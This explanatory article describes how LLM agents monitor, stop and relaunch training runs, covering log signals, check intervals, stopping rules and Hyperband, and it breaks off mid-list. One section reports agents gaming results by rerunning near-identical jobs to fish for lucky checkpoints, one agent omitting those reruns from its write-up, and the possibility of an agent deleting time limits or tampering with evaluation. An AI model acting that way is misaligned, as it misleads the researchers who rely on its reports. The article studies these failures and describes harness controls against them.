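# How LLM agents monitor, stop and repair long training runs

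## What does an agent do when it supervises a training job?

A training job, or run, is one execution of a program that adjusts the parameters of a machine-learning model over many steps, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). It may last five minutes or several weeks. A run can fail by crashing or, less noticeably, by continuing after the model has stopped improving. Engineers used to check the training curves every few hours and stop runs that had gone bad. Coding agents now do part of that work. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a task. An agent that can write a training script can also start it, read its output, stop it and rewrite it.

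### What a training log contains

At each training step, the program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A perfect prediction therefore adds zero, and a confident wrong one adds a lot. The program computes the shifts from the gradient, a vector with one number per parameter. The gradient norm is the length of this vector. If the norm jumps to fifty times its usual size, the program is about to change the model far more than in earlier steps, unless something caps the change.

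Sometimes a calculation has no defined result, for instance when the program subtracts infinity from infinity. Computers record the result as NaN, "not a number". Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad value in the loss can spread to every parameter within a single step. The job may well keep running after that, even though everything it computes is worthless.

The loss on training examples can also fall because the model has memorised them, so the program pauses at intervals to compute a validation score on examples it keeps out of training. It also saves checkpoints, which hold the parameters and the rest of the training state, so that training can resume from a checkpoint instead of starting over.

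Training compute is billed in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, whether busy or idle. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that held four GPUs for 19.0 hours, or 76 GPU-hours. The GPUs cost about $520 at cloud prices, and the agent's tokens cost about $2.

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, there are also rewards, entropy and often a KL penalty to track. The model samples several answers, or rollouts, to each problem. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mathematics recipe that samples eight. A grader, which may be a short program or another model, gives each answer a reward, and the training step makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Since a model can drift into strange text that happens to score well, many recipes subtract a KL penalty: a coefficient β times the average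 of ln(p_now / p_start) over the sampled tokens, where p_start is the probability under the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and near zero when it gives almost the same answer every time. In that case all eight rollouts get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. These jobs are hard to watch because the model produces its own training data, so a bad update also worsens the data for later updates.

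### The loop, and who does what

Whoever supervises a job goes round roughly the same loop:

1. The coding agent writes or edits the training script, and the harness launches it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and enforces limits.
2. The monitor samples signals from the running job. The monitor is the program or model that reads those signals and decides whether to let the job continue.
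3. The monitor tests its stopping predicates, which are conditions on the run's history so far that are either true or false.
4. If none is true, the job continues and the monitor goes back to sampling. If one is true, the harness ends the job, preferably after saving a checkpoint.
5. The agent writes a failure report: what failed, where, on what evidence, and with what suspected cause.
6. The agent revises the code or the training recipe, ideally only in the part that the report identifies.
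7. The agent or the harness checks the revision cheaply, for example with a test that needs no GPU.
8. The harness relaunches the job, from the beginning or from a checkpoint.

A few lines of code can monitor a training job for most of its life, because a running job rarely needs thought. *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents do research on post-training (the training that follows a language model's first long pass over text), gives an example of when the agent takes over. An agent had set up a program to watch the job's log and wake it when a given event appeared, and the program woke it when the job had validated its checkpoint at step 25. The agent then diagnosed a problem and repaired it in a single turn. It wrote a short program to compare the model's validation answers before training with those at step 25, and found that training had not reduced the number of answers that looped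 until they hit the length limit. The looping appeared when the model always picked its most likely next token, as it did in validation, but the training rollouts were sampled randomly. So the agent read the trainer's code, wrote a new sampling routine that generated some of the rollouts the same way as in validation, and went on to train with it.

Pakhomov and colleagues divide the work similarly. Their agent plans which jobs are needed to answer a question, then ordinary code runs the plan and calls the agent only when a result needs judging. Tang and colleagues go further and use separate agents for monitoring and research. A crash needs a quick response while a stalled run needs long study, and the context (the text an agent can keep in view) of an agent that does both fills up with log output.

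The harness keeps the records and controls the training job. Twinkle's *Auto Research*, the documentation for one harness, describes a folder for each run with one line of metrics per step, the combined output, and every earlier version of the script, so an agent can look up which code produced which curve. This harness can also pause a job, resume it, or stop it with a final checkpoint. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing research agents, the harness also enforces a spending limit. Each service checks the remaining budget before it executes a call, and when the budget runs out, the harness ends even a training run in progress. The harness should enforce spending limits because an agent can misread or ignore limits written in its instructions.

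Humans do less in this arrangement, but they still define success. In Tang and colleagues' system, researchers specify the initial model, data, objectives, budget and permitted tools. The agents may then rewrite rewards, losses and code, but the evaluation stays fixed, and only the researchers can change the objectives, open new data sources or set the budget for the next stage.

### The simplest case: autoresearch

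Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a very small version of this loop, in March 2026. It has three main files. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains a small language model and its training loop. It may not edit `prepare.py`, which loads the data and computes the score. The human writes `program.md`, a page of plain-language instructions. Each run trains for five minutes of wall-clock time on a single GPU, and then the script prints the score. If the score beats that of the best completed run so far, the agent keeps its change; otherwise it restores the old file and tries something else. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

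The number is validation bits per byte, and lower is better. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which uses the same setup, gives the calculation:

val_bpb = (sum of −ln p over all validation tokens) / (bytes of validation text × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss into bits. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens, as an ordinary loss does, allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, which raises its average loss per token.

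The training script stops itself after 300 seconds. It also stops immediately if the loss exceeds 100, according to VibeCodeHQ, a site that describes the code. Under the instructions in a version of *autoresearch* for Apple computers, the agent kills any run that passes ten minutes and counts it as a failure. After a crash, it reads the last fifty lines of the log. If the cause is a typo or a missing import, it fixes the error and runs the script again. If the idea itself is broken, it writes "crash" in a table and moves on. The failure report is one row of that table, with a note such as "double model width (OOM)" (OOM means the GPU ran out of memory). *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) also counts a run as failed if it ends without a final loss that the harness can read.

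The agent itself has no stopping rule, so the loop runs until someone interrupts it. Its instructions forbid it to ask whether to continue, since the human might be asleep. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) adapts this setup for medical models and limits the number of rounds.

CodeCut's *Automate Model Tuning with an Agentic Training Loop* shows the cycle in a simplified imitation. The unmodified script scored a validation loss of 2.1321. The agent's first two edits produced no score and its third scored 2.8146, so the loop discarded all three. The fourth scored 1.8189, and the loop kept it as the new best version.

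Karpathy's own agent had a much lower hit rate. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, about one in 35, and that the same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. (Five-minute runs end to end would give only 576 in 48 hours, so presumably some crashed early or the agent ran for more than 48 hours.) Critics answered that this was AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that Google and others had practised for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. Both sides have a point, because the agent can change anything in the file but, according to the code walkthrough *karpathy/autoresearch*, mostly changes settings such as learning rates.

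### Why five minutes need little watching and five days need a lot

The agent in autoresearch does almost no monitoring, which seems about right for runs this short. Every run gets the same five minutes, so the agent can compare final scores instead of predicting them from partial curves. Stopping a poor candidate at minute three would save two minutes but risk a false stop, which is ending a run that would have succeeded or beaten the incumbent. An unnoticed failure wastes at most ten minutes, or a sixth of a GPU-hour, before the agent kills the run.

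Trying a method and scoring it still works when runs are somewhat longer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that work this way, training a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU per attempt. But in a job like the 14.7-day run that Tang and colleagues supervised on 224 GPUs, a failure that goes unnoticed for eight hours overnight wastes 1,792 GPU-hours, more than ten thousand times the worst case in autoresearch. Discarding the run and starting again also stops being sensible, because it loses days of training. CodeCut likewise calls the keep-or-discard loop a poor fit when each run is costly.

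Timeouts also stop working when nobody knows how long a run should take. A ten-minute limit makes sense only if runs are known to take about five. *PaperClaw* (2026), a system whose experiments can run for hours, deliberately has no timeout, on the grounds that an arbitrary deadline would kill the long experiments that matter most. Its monitor follows the stream of events, checks that the process is still alive, and marks the job as interrupted if the process has died. This protects good runs but doesn't catch a job that is still running and learning nothing, which requires a monitor that can read the training signals.

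Some faults take days to show. Tang and colleagues deliberately created such a case by training a model on mathematics problems with a simple grader and no KL penalty. They left the recipe unchanged in one run and let their agents revise it in another. The unchanged run began normally and kept pace with the supervised run for a while, but by step 64 its accuracy had fallen to 56.05%, from 65.53% at the start. The supervised run took about 115.5 hours to complete the same 64 steps, or nearly two hours a step. At that pace, a five-minute trial would have ended before the first update, and a trial of several hours would probably have looked fine.

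### Watching the job and watching the agent

An agent could have launched that decaying run in good faith, followed every instruction and reported every number honestly, and the job would still have failed. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the agent's commands, because the evidence is in the validation scores and in the rollouts that the grader marks incorrectly. Monitoring the job means reading that evidence, which is a separate task from monitoring the agent by reading its commands, its reasoning and its claims about its results. An agent can also misbehave while its job trains normally.

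In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique. Both struggled and began rerunning near-identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. Each job may have run correctly, so finding the problem requires comparing the jobs or reading the transcripts. In its transcripts, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns.

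An agent can also fail before there is a job to watch. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent sketched a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction, and stopped after about 65 seconds without writing any experiment code, so there was never a loss curve to monitor. Cerebras' *how to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes a partial remedy in the harness. A plain script starts a fresh agent for every experiment, so when one call ends or crashes, the next begins from the files on disk.

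An agent's fault is harder to catch when it improves the job's numbers. According to the walkthrough in *karpathy/autoresearch*, nothing in the code stops the agent from deleting the five-minute limit or tampering with the evaluation function. A run without the limit would train for longer and might well score better, so a monitor that checks only the loss would miss the problem. The walkthrough concludes that written instructions were enough for this setup with Claude, Anthropic's model. That is a fair conclusion about one project in which the agent behaved well, but it is weak evidence for a job that uses hundreds of GPUs. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) relies less on good behaviour, since its agents can edit the training recipe but the code that scores the result is outside the files they may change.

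## Which signals does the monitor read, and how often?

Checking whether a training process is still running takes almost no compute. Checking whether the model's answers have improved takes GPU time, and a person or a program has to grade them. A monitor therefore usually reads the simple signals often and the more demanding ones rarely, and no signal reveals every fault.

### What each signal catches and misses

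If the operating system no longer lists the process, the job has finished or crashed. The exit code, a number that a process returns when it ends, is a poor guide to why a job crashed. In *GPUAlert*, Agarwal and Ekbal (2026) describe a wrapper that starts a training command, waits for it to exit and sorts any failure into one of 15 classes, such as a missing file or a full GPU memory. Using the exit code alone, they got a macro-F1 of 0.133. Macro-F1 averages a score for precision and recall over all the classes, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Matching the log against a list of text patterns, with the most specific first, got 0.997 on the twelve classes they had reproduced on a real GPU, and the wrapper added only about 3 milliseconds per job. They had injected those faults themselves, but the patterns also correctly classified 23 of 24 logs from public issue trackers, which is a fairer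 test, though a small one. One pattern matches a NaN loss, but the wrapper classifies the log only after the process ends, so it can't help with a job that keeps training on NaNs.

GPU activity is almost as easy to read, through NVIDIA's command-line tool `nvidia-smi`. A live process with idle GPUs has probably stalled, perhaps while waiting for data. Busy GPUs are weaker evidence that a run is progressing, because a GPU that is waiting for another can register as fully used. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that checks training software. The paper reports 61 problems that the system found across three frameworks and five models. In one, a run across several machines never finished its first step. Every GPU was busy, but the job wrote no log line, and one exchange of data between GPUs stayed pending.

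The last lines of the log would expose that hang, because the newest line stops changing. They also hold the error message after most crashes. But an agent can misread a frozen log. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports that some agents kept polling stalled or crashed jobs, in one case with more than 55 monitoring messages about an unchanged line. It also describes an agent that blamed a frozen log on buffering. Programs do often hold output in memory before writing it, so a monitor should compare a quiet log with another signal, such as the age of the newest checkpoint. The log also doesn't reveal a fault that produces ordinary-looking lines.

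Training code usually reports the loss and gradient norm at every step, and a few lines of code can test them. When engineers trained BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, the gradient norm began to climb steadily after about 12,000 steps, or four and a half days. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that some sudden jumps in the gradient norm coincided with jumps in the validation loss. The engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the climb and lowered the learning rate, the first of several fixes they tried.

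Both numbers can look healthy while the run is wrong. Of the 61 problems in Wen and colleagues' list, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued with no error and a falling loss. In one of these, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices, and training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so the typical p had dropped from about 23% to about one in 26 million. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed the system's whole-run checks, which test whether training is stable but don't test the value of the loss. A monitor could catch this fault by comparing the first loss with a known good one.

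Other silent faults leave no such clue. In another case from Wen and colleagues, the loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed kept their old values, because the low-precision number format lost the small updates. *TTrace* (2025) shows a bug that became visible in the loss only after 4,000 steps. Until then, the loss and gradient norm stayed close to those of a correct run.

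Reinforcement learning offers an earlier signal. Many systems use one program to generate the model's answers and another to compute the updates, and the two should assign the same probability to the same token. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) tracks the gap between these probabilities in a run that the researchers deliberately distorted. The gap grew noticeably while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal, and all three were abnormal by the time training collapsed. Logging this gap may give a monitor earlier warning, though a distorted run is only indirect evidence about ordinary ones.

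The validation score takes more compute, because the job has to run the model on held-out examples. It can reveal that a run is learning too little. In *Numbat*, Tran and Dang (2026) describe trying to train an object detector with their own training software. The score stayed at about a fifth of its target for 43 epochs (passes over the training data), or roughly a day and a half, before a person noticed. The run had not crashed or produced a NaN, and the loss was still falling.

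They then added a sidecar, a small separate program that polls the run every ten minutes. It pauses or ends the run if the validation score drops more than 20% below a reference curve, stops improving or diverges. They recorded the curve by training with an established implementation on the same machine for 30 epochs. Over the 500-epoch run that followed, the sidecar polled 1,403 times and never intervened. That is good evidence against false alarms in this run, but it doesn't show how reliably the sidecar would catch a bad run. The curve also has to match the training recipe. An earlier curve, recorded with weaker data augmentation (random changes to the training images), had made a run appear to be falling behind.

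The validation code can be wrong too. Tran and Dang found a fault in their validation code that made the score noisy and too low, which hid real progress and could make a good run look like a failure. Validation can also share a fault with training. Wen and colleagues found that one framework omitted the end-of-reply token from the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model never learned to end its replies. A validation loss that skips the same token would look fine, but if the monitor sampled a few replies, they would probably run on to the length limit.

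Sampled outputs take the most work to interpret, since a grader, a language model or a person has to read them. Reading a few samples is also unlikely to reveal small numerical faults. Wen and colleagues describe such a fault, in which a run resumed from a checkpoint without restoring the step count of its optimizer (the code that turns gradients into parameter changes). Its loss differed by as much as 3.7% from that of a run that had never stopped, while identical runs without a restart stayed within 0.02% of each other.

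### Deep Researcher Agent: no model calls while training runs

*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes an open-source framework, released in April 2026, that reads only the three signals easiest to collect. A language model plans an experiment, edits the code and launches the job. Zhang argues that the model "has nothing useful to contribute" during training, so the framework does not call it again until the training process ends. Every 15 minutes by default, ordinary code checks that the process is alive, checks GPU activity with `nvidia-smi`, and copies the last 50 lines of the training log into a local record. When the process ends, the framework gives the collected log lines to the model, which analyses the result and plans the next experiment.

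Four copies of the agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, ran four research projects on four GPU servers for more than 30 days and completed over 500 cycles. In the best project, the agent tried more than 200 configurations and improved the target metric by 52% over the starting point. Most of the gain came in the first 50 experiments. A human gave new directions about every three to five days.

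Before every launch, the agent must complete a dry run, typically two training steps. It caught errors in 18% of planned experiments before they used a full run's GPU time. Common causes were missing imports, arrays of mismatched shapes, and settings that no longer fitted the edited code. Fewer than 3% of the runs that passed later crashed, so the dry run seems to have caught most of the crashes.

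A dry run can't catch much beyond crashes. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 reproduced cases from programs that use PyTorch, a common training library. Thirteen raise an exception, nine are silent bugs, and six are questions rather than bugs. Two training steps could trigger many of the thirteen exceptions but would usually finish without revealing the silent bugs. A dry run should also include the longest examples. Wen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash without trouble on texts of a few hundred tokens, then ran out of memory in the first step on a dataset with texts of up to 4,914 tokens.

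Zhang's case for leaving the model out rests on cost. Suppose training takes 8 hours and an agent calls the model every 5 minutes:

8 × 60 / 5 = 96 calls

96 calls × about 2,000 tokens = about 192,000 tokens, or about $0.50

The paper's cost figures are inconsistent. Its introduction puts naive polling at over $50 a day, but its table gives $1.60. That total consists of $0.50 for the 96 calls, $0.94 for 180 more during 15 idle hours, and $0.16 for the agent's active work. To reach $50 with the same number of calls, each would need about 65,000 tokens instead of 2,000. An agent that includes its whole history in every call could use that many. *LLMZero* (2026) reports API fees of $635 to $1,146 per task for one such agent, 73 times the cost of a design with fixed prompts.

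Deep Researcher Agent's own headline cost, $0.08 per 24-hour cycle, also looks too low. The table lists $0.05 for planning, $0.08 for writing and launching the experiment, and $0.03 for analysing the result, which add up to $0.16. The headline figure may leave out the middle phase, since planning and analysis alone come to $0.08, but the agent is cheap to run at either figure.

The saving is small compared with the cost of a GPU. At the cloud prices in Pakhomov and colleagues' example, about $6.84 per GPU-hour, the $0.50 that Zhang saves on an 8-hour run buys less than five minutes of one GPU. Suppose the run diverges at the end of the first hour but the process stays alive. The process check passes, the GPU is busy, and the harness records a log full of NaNs every 15 minutes without acting on it. The failure reaches the model seven hours later, after about $48 of GPU time has been wasted.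 Polling every 5 minutes would pay for itself if it prevented this waste in about one run in 95.

Instead of polling with a model, the harness could check the log lines it already has for NaN or an exploding loss. This would take a few more lines of code and no model calls. But the check needs the numbers, which Zhang's harness extracts with text patterns that can miss an unfamiliar log format. Zhang suggests that jobs write their metrics as structured records. *AI Training Manager* (2026), a system that adjusts a job while it runs, monitors structured telemetry.

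### How long to wait between checks

A simple model shows how the best interval depends on the price of a check and the size of the job. It is an illustration, and its inputs are rough. Let

- m be the cost of one check, in dollars,
- g be the cost of one hour of wasted GPU time for the whole job,
- f be the number of faults per hour, and
- d be the time between checks, in hours.

The monitor makes 1/d checks per hour, at a cost of m/d. A fault is equally likely at any moment between two checks, so on average the job runs for another d/2 hours before the next check finds it. Faults therefore waste f·g·d/2 dollars per hour. Together:

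cost per hour = m/d + f·g·d/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The derivative with respect to d is −m/d² + f·g/2, which equals zero at

d = √(2m / (f·g))

At that interval the two terms are equal, and the total is √(2·m·f·g).

For a single GPU at $6.84 an hour, with an assumed one fault per 100 hours and a model call at $0.0052, as in Zhang's calculation, the best interval is √(0.0104 / 0.0684) = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes. Monitoring and wasted GPU time then cost about 2.7 cents an hour. The exact interval hardly matters here, since the total is 6.5 cents an hour with checks every 5 minutes and 3.9 cents with hourly checks. If each call used 65,000 tokens, the best interval would be about two and a quarter hours.

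For a large cluster, Agarwal and Ekbal cite a study of Meta's machines in which a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for about 7.9 hours on average before its first failure. So f is about 0.127, and g is about $7,000. The best interval falls to 12 seconds, which costs about $3 an hour in total. Zhang's default of 15 minutes would cost about $111 an hour, nearly all of it in wasted GPU time.

A language model may need longer than 12 seconds to read the log and answer, so on a cluster the frequent checks have to be ordinary code. These checks take almost no time, so the formula gives an interval close to zero. In practice, the useful checking rate is limited by how often the signal changes. Tran and Dang's sidecar polled almost three times for every new validation score, so most polls could not find a new one. In the long reinforcement-learning run that Tang and colleagues supervised, a step took nearly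 two hours, so reading the reward every 15 minutes would mostly have returned the same number.

The formula also assumes that every check catches the fault, but a check can miss it, as happened with the silent bugs. It further assumes that faults are equally likely throughout the run, but Agarwal and Ekbal cite evidence from a language-model datacentre that failures cluster early, which is a reason to check more often at the start. Finally, the formula leaves out the work lost since the last checkpoint, which faster detection of a crash can't recover.

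### Jobs that outlive their monitor

Frequent checks don't help if the job stops when the monitor does. If an agent starts training as an ordinary command inside its own session, the job may be killed when the session ends. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how PaperClaw avoids this by running each experiment as a detached job in its own process. The job writes a status record and an append-only event stream, adding new lines to the end and never changing old ones. A monitor that restarts can therefore read the stream from the beginning, or from the last line it processed, without missing any events.

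The agent may also need to keep running when the training job loses its GPUs. On a shared cluster, more urgent jobs can take them at any time. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), the agent runs in a separate container that stays up without the GPUs, and its files and experiment history are still there when the GPUs come back.

PaperClaw sets no timeout, but it checks the hardware beforehand and skips any experiment that needs more than the machine has. A PaperClaw job that hangs without exiting could therefore hold its GPUs until someone checks on it. *Trainee*, an open-source program that runs a project's training command repeatedly with new settings, tracks the job's output, the times at which log files change and optional heartbeat files, but only a time limit can automatically stop a run in progress. That limit can kill a run that is slow but healthy.

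### Cheap code that wakes a model

A tiered monitor lets ordinary code do the frequent checks and calls a model only when something needs judgement. The documentation page AutoResearch's *Monitoring* describes one for a multi-agent system (a different one from Karpathy's). For the first 1,000 steps, when it expects most failures, the main agent watches the log every few seconds. After that, a patrol script runs every 30 minutes and alerts the agent only if there is trouble. The default checks are:

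| Signal | First 1,000 steps | Later patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Process | no separate check | alert and try a restart if it has died |
| Loss | stop on NaN or infinity; warn if the average over 100 steps isn't falling | warn after two flat patrols in a row |
| Gradient norm | at 100 or more, lower the learning rate or cap the gradient | no check |
| GPU | look for a data bottleneck at 50% use or less; shrink the batch at 95% of memory | alert above 85 °C |
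| Storage | no check | alert below 10 GB free; warn if the last checkpoint is over two hours old |

The documentation gives no measurements behind these numbers, and some will suit only certain jobs. BloombergGPT's engineers capped the gradient norm at 1.0 and later at 0.3, so in a run like theirs the norm could climb dangerously and still stay far below 100. The page also says the patrols use none of the model's context, but they may still require model calls. It names CronCreate as the scheduler, and Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes a tool of that name in Claude Code, its coding agent, that schedules prompts to the model. If AutoResearch uses that tool, every patrol makes at least a short model call. A scheduler outside the agent avoids this. For example, in Alibaba Cloud's *Monitor GPUs with OpenClaw*, a scheduled script reads the GPUs' use, memory and temperature and sends a message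 only when a value is abnormal.

Event-driven waking drops the model's timer altogether. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a Monitor tool to Claude Code, and the first example it gave was following a training run. The agent writes a small script that runs in the background, and each line the script prints reaches the model as a new message. Between messages, the model can do other work or nothing. The script may still poll a file every few seconds, but those polls use no tokens. For a long run, the agent has to mark the watch as persistent, or it will end at a deadline. The watch also ends when the session does, so the training job should still run detached.

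The agent then sees only what the script prints. If the script prints a line only when the job saves a checkpoint, a crash produces no message, and the agent may wait indefinitely. The description of *monitor* (2026), a similar open-source tool, warns that a lack of output does not mean the job is succeeding and that the filter must cover failures as well. However, a filter that prints every training step brings back the overhead of polling.

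Even a careful filter matches only the events its author thought of. In Tran and Dang's stalled run, a script that waited for errors, NaNs or a rising loss would have printed nothing for 43 epochs. Routine milestones should therefore trigger some wake-ups too, whether one agent handles them or several share the work, as the four monitoring roles do in Tang and colleagues' system. The agent in *Athanor* found the looping answers when it woke after a scheduled validation.

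## How are stopping conditions defined?

Formally, a stopping predicate is a function S of what the monitor knows. Let x₁, …, x_t be everything the monitor has read up to check t (losses, validation scores, timestamps, the exit code), and let C be what it knew beforehand, such as the recipe, the budget and the results of earlier runs. Then

S(x₁, …, x_t; C) = 1 (stop) or 0 (continue)

and the harness ends the run at the first check where S = 1. The function may use only readings that already exist. Someone who tunes a rule on finished curves can break this condition by accident, for instance by smoothing the loss with a window that includes later steps.

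If engineers knew how likely every possible continuation of a curve was, they could calculate the best stopping condition. *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies* (2019) derives such a policy. When tuning image classifiers, the policy improved on random search by an order of magnitude if it had an accurate prior (a correct description of which curves are likely), but the gains were not comparable without one. Nobody has an accurate prior for a recipe an agent has just invented, so practical monitors use simpler rules.

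### Faults, budgets and plateaus

The simplest rules look for hard faults:

S = 1 if the loss is NaN or infinite, or the process has exited with a non-zero code, or the log has had no new line for k minutes

A program can finish training, print its score and then fail while shutting down, so the harness in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* counts a non-zero exit from training as a crash only if the log contains no valid score. The silence limit k must exceed the longest gap between log lines in a healthy run. If a job normally writes a line every 20 seconds but writes nothing for six minutes during validation, a monitor with k = 5 minutes would kill it at its first validation.

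Budget rules ignore the quality of the run:

S = 1 if hours ≥ H, or GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour ≥ M, or attempts ≥ N

At $6.84 per GPU-hour, a job on eight GPUs costs $54.72 an hour, so a $500 limit ends it after about nine hours. The limit on attempts matters when an agent keeps relaunching a script that crashes in the same way. One task in the specialist-agent system limits training to 600 seconds, plus a tolerance of five seconds because the program can't stop halfway through a step. Evaluation has a limit of exactly 600 seconds.

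A plateau rule ends a run that has stopped improving. It has two settings: the patience p, a number of checks, and δ, the smallest improvement that counts. For validation losses v₁, …, v_t, where lower is better:

S = 1 if min(v_{t−p+1}, …, v_t) > min(v₁, …, v_{t−p}) − δ

The rule fires when the best of the last p readings fails to beat the best earlier reading by at least δ. For example, with p = 3, δ = 0.01 and readings of 2.40, 2.30, 2.295, 2.31 and 2.298, the best recent value at the fifth check is 2.295 and the best earlier value is 2.30. The improvement is only 0.005, so the rule fires.

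Noise can mislead this rule. If one validation score comes out 0.02 too low by chance, the model has to improve by 0.02 before later scores can match it, and the rule may stop the run before then. The start of training can also mislead it. Many recipes begin with a tiny learning rate and raise it gradually, which engineers call warmup. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flat loss during warmup need not mean that training has converged.

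The same kinds of rule can end a whole search. The supervisor of the specialist agents stops after 48 hours, or after four hours without an improvement, whichever comes first.

### Comparing a run with other runs

A run can be healthy, within budget and still improving, yet clearly worse than its rivals. The median stopping rule compares it with completed runs at the same point in training:

S = 1 if min(v₁, …, v_t) > the median, over completed runs, of each run's average loss up to check t

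Ray, an open-source library for running jobs across many machines, includes this rule. To see how lenient it is, suppose three completed runs had these losses at their first three checks:

| Run | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The median of the averages is 2.7, so a new run whose best loss by check 3 is 2.65 continues, even though A and B had much lower losses by then. The averages include the high losses at the start, which makes the median easier for a new run to beat. By default, Ray waits until a run has trained for 60 seconds and requires at least three runs for the comparison. On a job that lasts days, 60 seconds may not cover warmup, so the user has to raise that limit.

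The median rule suits a search in which a typical run is worth finishing. When the goal is to beat the incumbent, the rule will let an agent finish many runs that are better than average but have no chance of winning.

Successive halving instead starts a batch of runs together and repeatedly drops the worse half. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took the method from an earlier paper and analysed it for training runs. With n runs and a total budget of B steps, it works like this:

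```
survivors = all n runs
repeat ceil(log2(n)) times:
    train each survivor for B / (number of survivors × ceil(log2(n))) more steps
    rank the survivors by current validation loss
    drop the worse half
```

With eight runs sharing a total of 24,000 steps, each of the three rounds uses 8,000 steps. All eight runs train for 1,000 steps each, four continue for another 2,000 each, and two continue for another 4,000 each. The winner trains for 7,000 steps in total, whereas an equal split would give every run 3,000.

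Whether the winner is the best run depends on how quickly the loss curves settle. Let γ(t) be a limit on how far any run's loss can still be from its final value after t steps. If the final losses of two runs differ by Δ, their current losses are certain to be in the right order once γ(t) < Δ/2. For final losses of 2.30 and 2.34, the order is certain once each run is less than 0.02 from its final loss. Because γ is unknown and could shrink arbitrarily slowly, Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that no finite amount of training can prove that a given run is not the best. Their algorithm makes sensible use of a fixed budget but doesn't guarantee finding the best run. In their experiments, it typically reached comparable test accuracy about ten times faster than the baselines.

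Successive halving also leaves a choice open: many runs with little training each, or a few runs with more. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, handle this by trying several combinations, which they call brackets. Hyperband takes two inputs: R, the most training any run may receive, and η, where each cut keeps the best 1/η of the runs. Their example uses R = 81 passes over the training data and η = 3:

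| Runs started | Passes before the first cut | Survivors and their total passes |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 27 runs at 3, 9 at 9, 3 at 27, 1 at 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 9 runs at 9, 3 at 27, 1 at 81 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 runs at 27, 1 at 81 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 runs at 81 |
| 5 | 81 | no cut |

The paper's general formula would start 34, 15 and 8 runs in the middle three brackets, slightly more than in the example. The last bracket is plain random search, which protects against problems where early losses don't help predict final results. On a small digit classifier, the bracket that started 27 runs did best, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to pick that bracket in advance. On three larger image tasks, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search. But on one of them, street-view house numbers, a method that combined early stopping with a learned model of which settings work did better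 than Hyperband.

These methods suit a batch of settings chosen beforehand. An agent in Karpathy's loop reads one result before it writes the next experiment, so it has no batch to halve, although it could write eight variants at once and treat them as a batch. The methods also rank runs by current loss, which is risky if the loss curves later cross. Zhao and colleagues replayed pretraining sweeps from two projects, Marin and DCLM, and continued only the leading runs after 20% of training. They had to continue a quarter of the runs in Marin and half in DCLM to keep the average gap from the best final loss within 1% of each sweep's range.

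### Forecasting the final score: AutoResearch-RL

A monitor can also predict where a curve will end and compare that prediction with the incumbent. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, built such a rule into a version of Karpathy's five-minute loop in March 2026. In their version, reinforcement learning also updates the agent according to the scores. During each run, a separate module does the following:

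1. Every 30 seconds, it fits the curve L(t) = a·t^(−b) + c to the losses so far by least squares, with a, b and c all zero or above. The constant c is the level that the loss approaches, and a and b describe how far above that level it starts and how fast it falls.
2. It extends the curve to the end of the run, at 300 seconds, to get a forecast.
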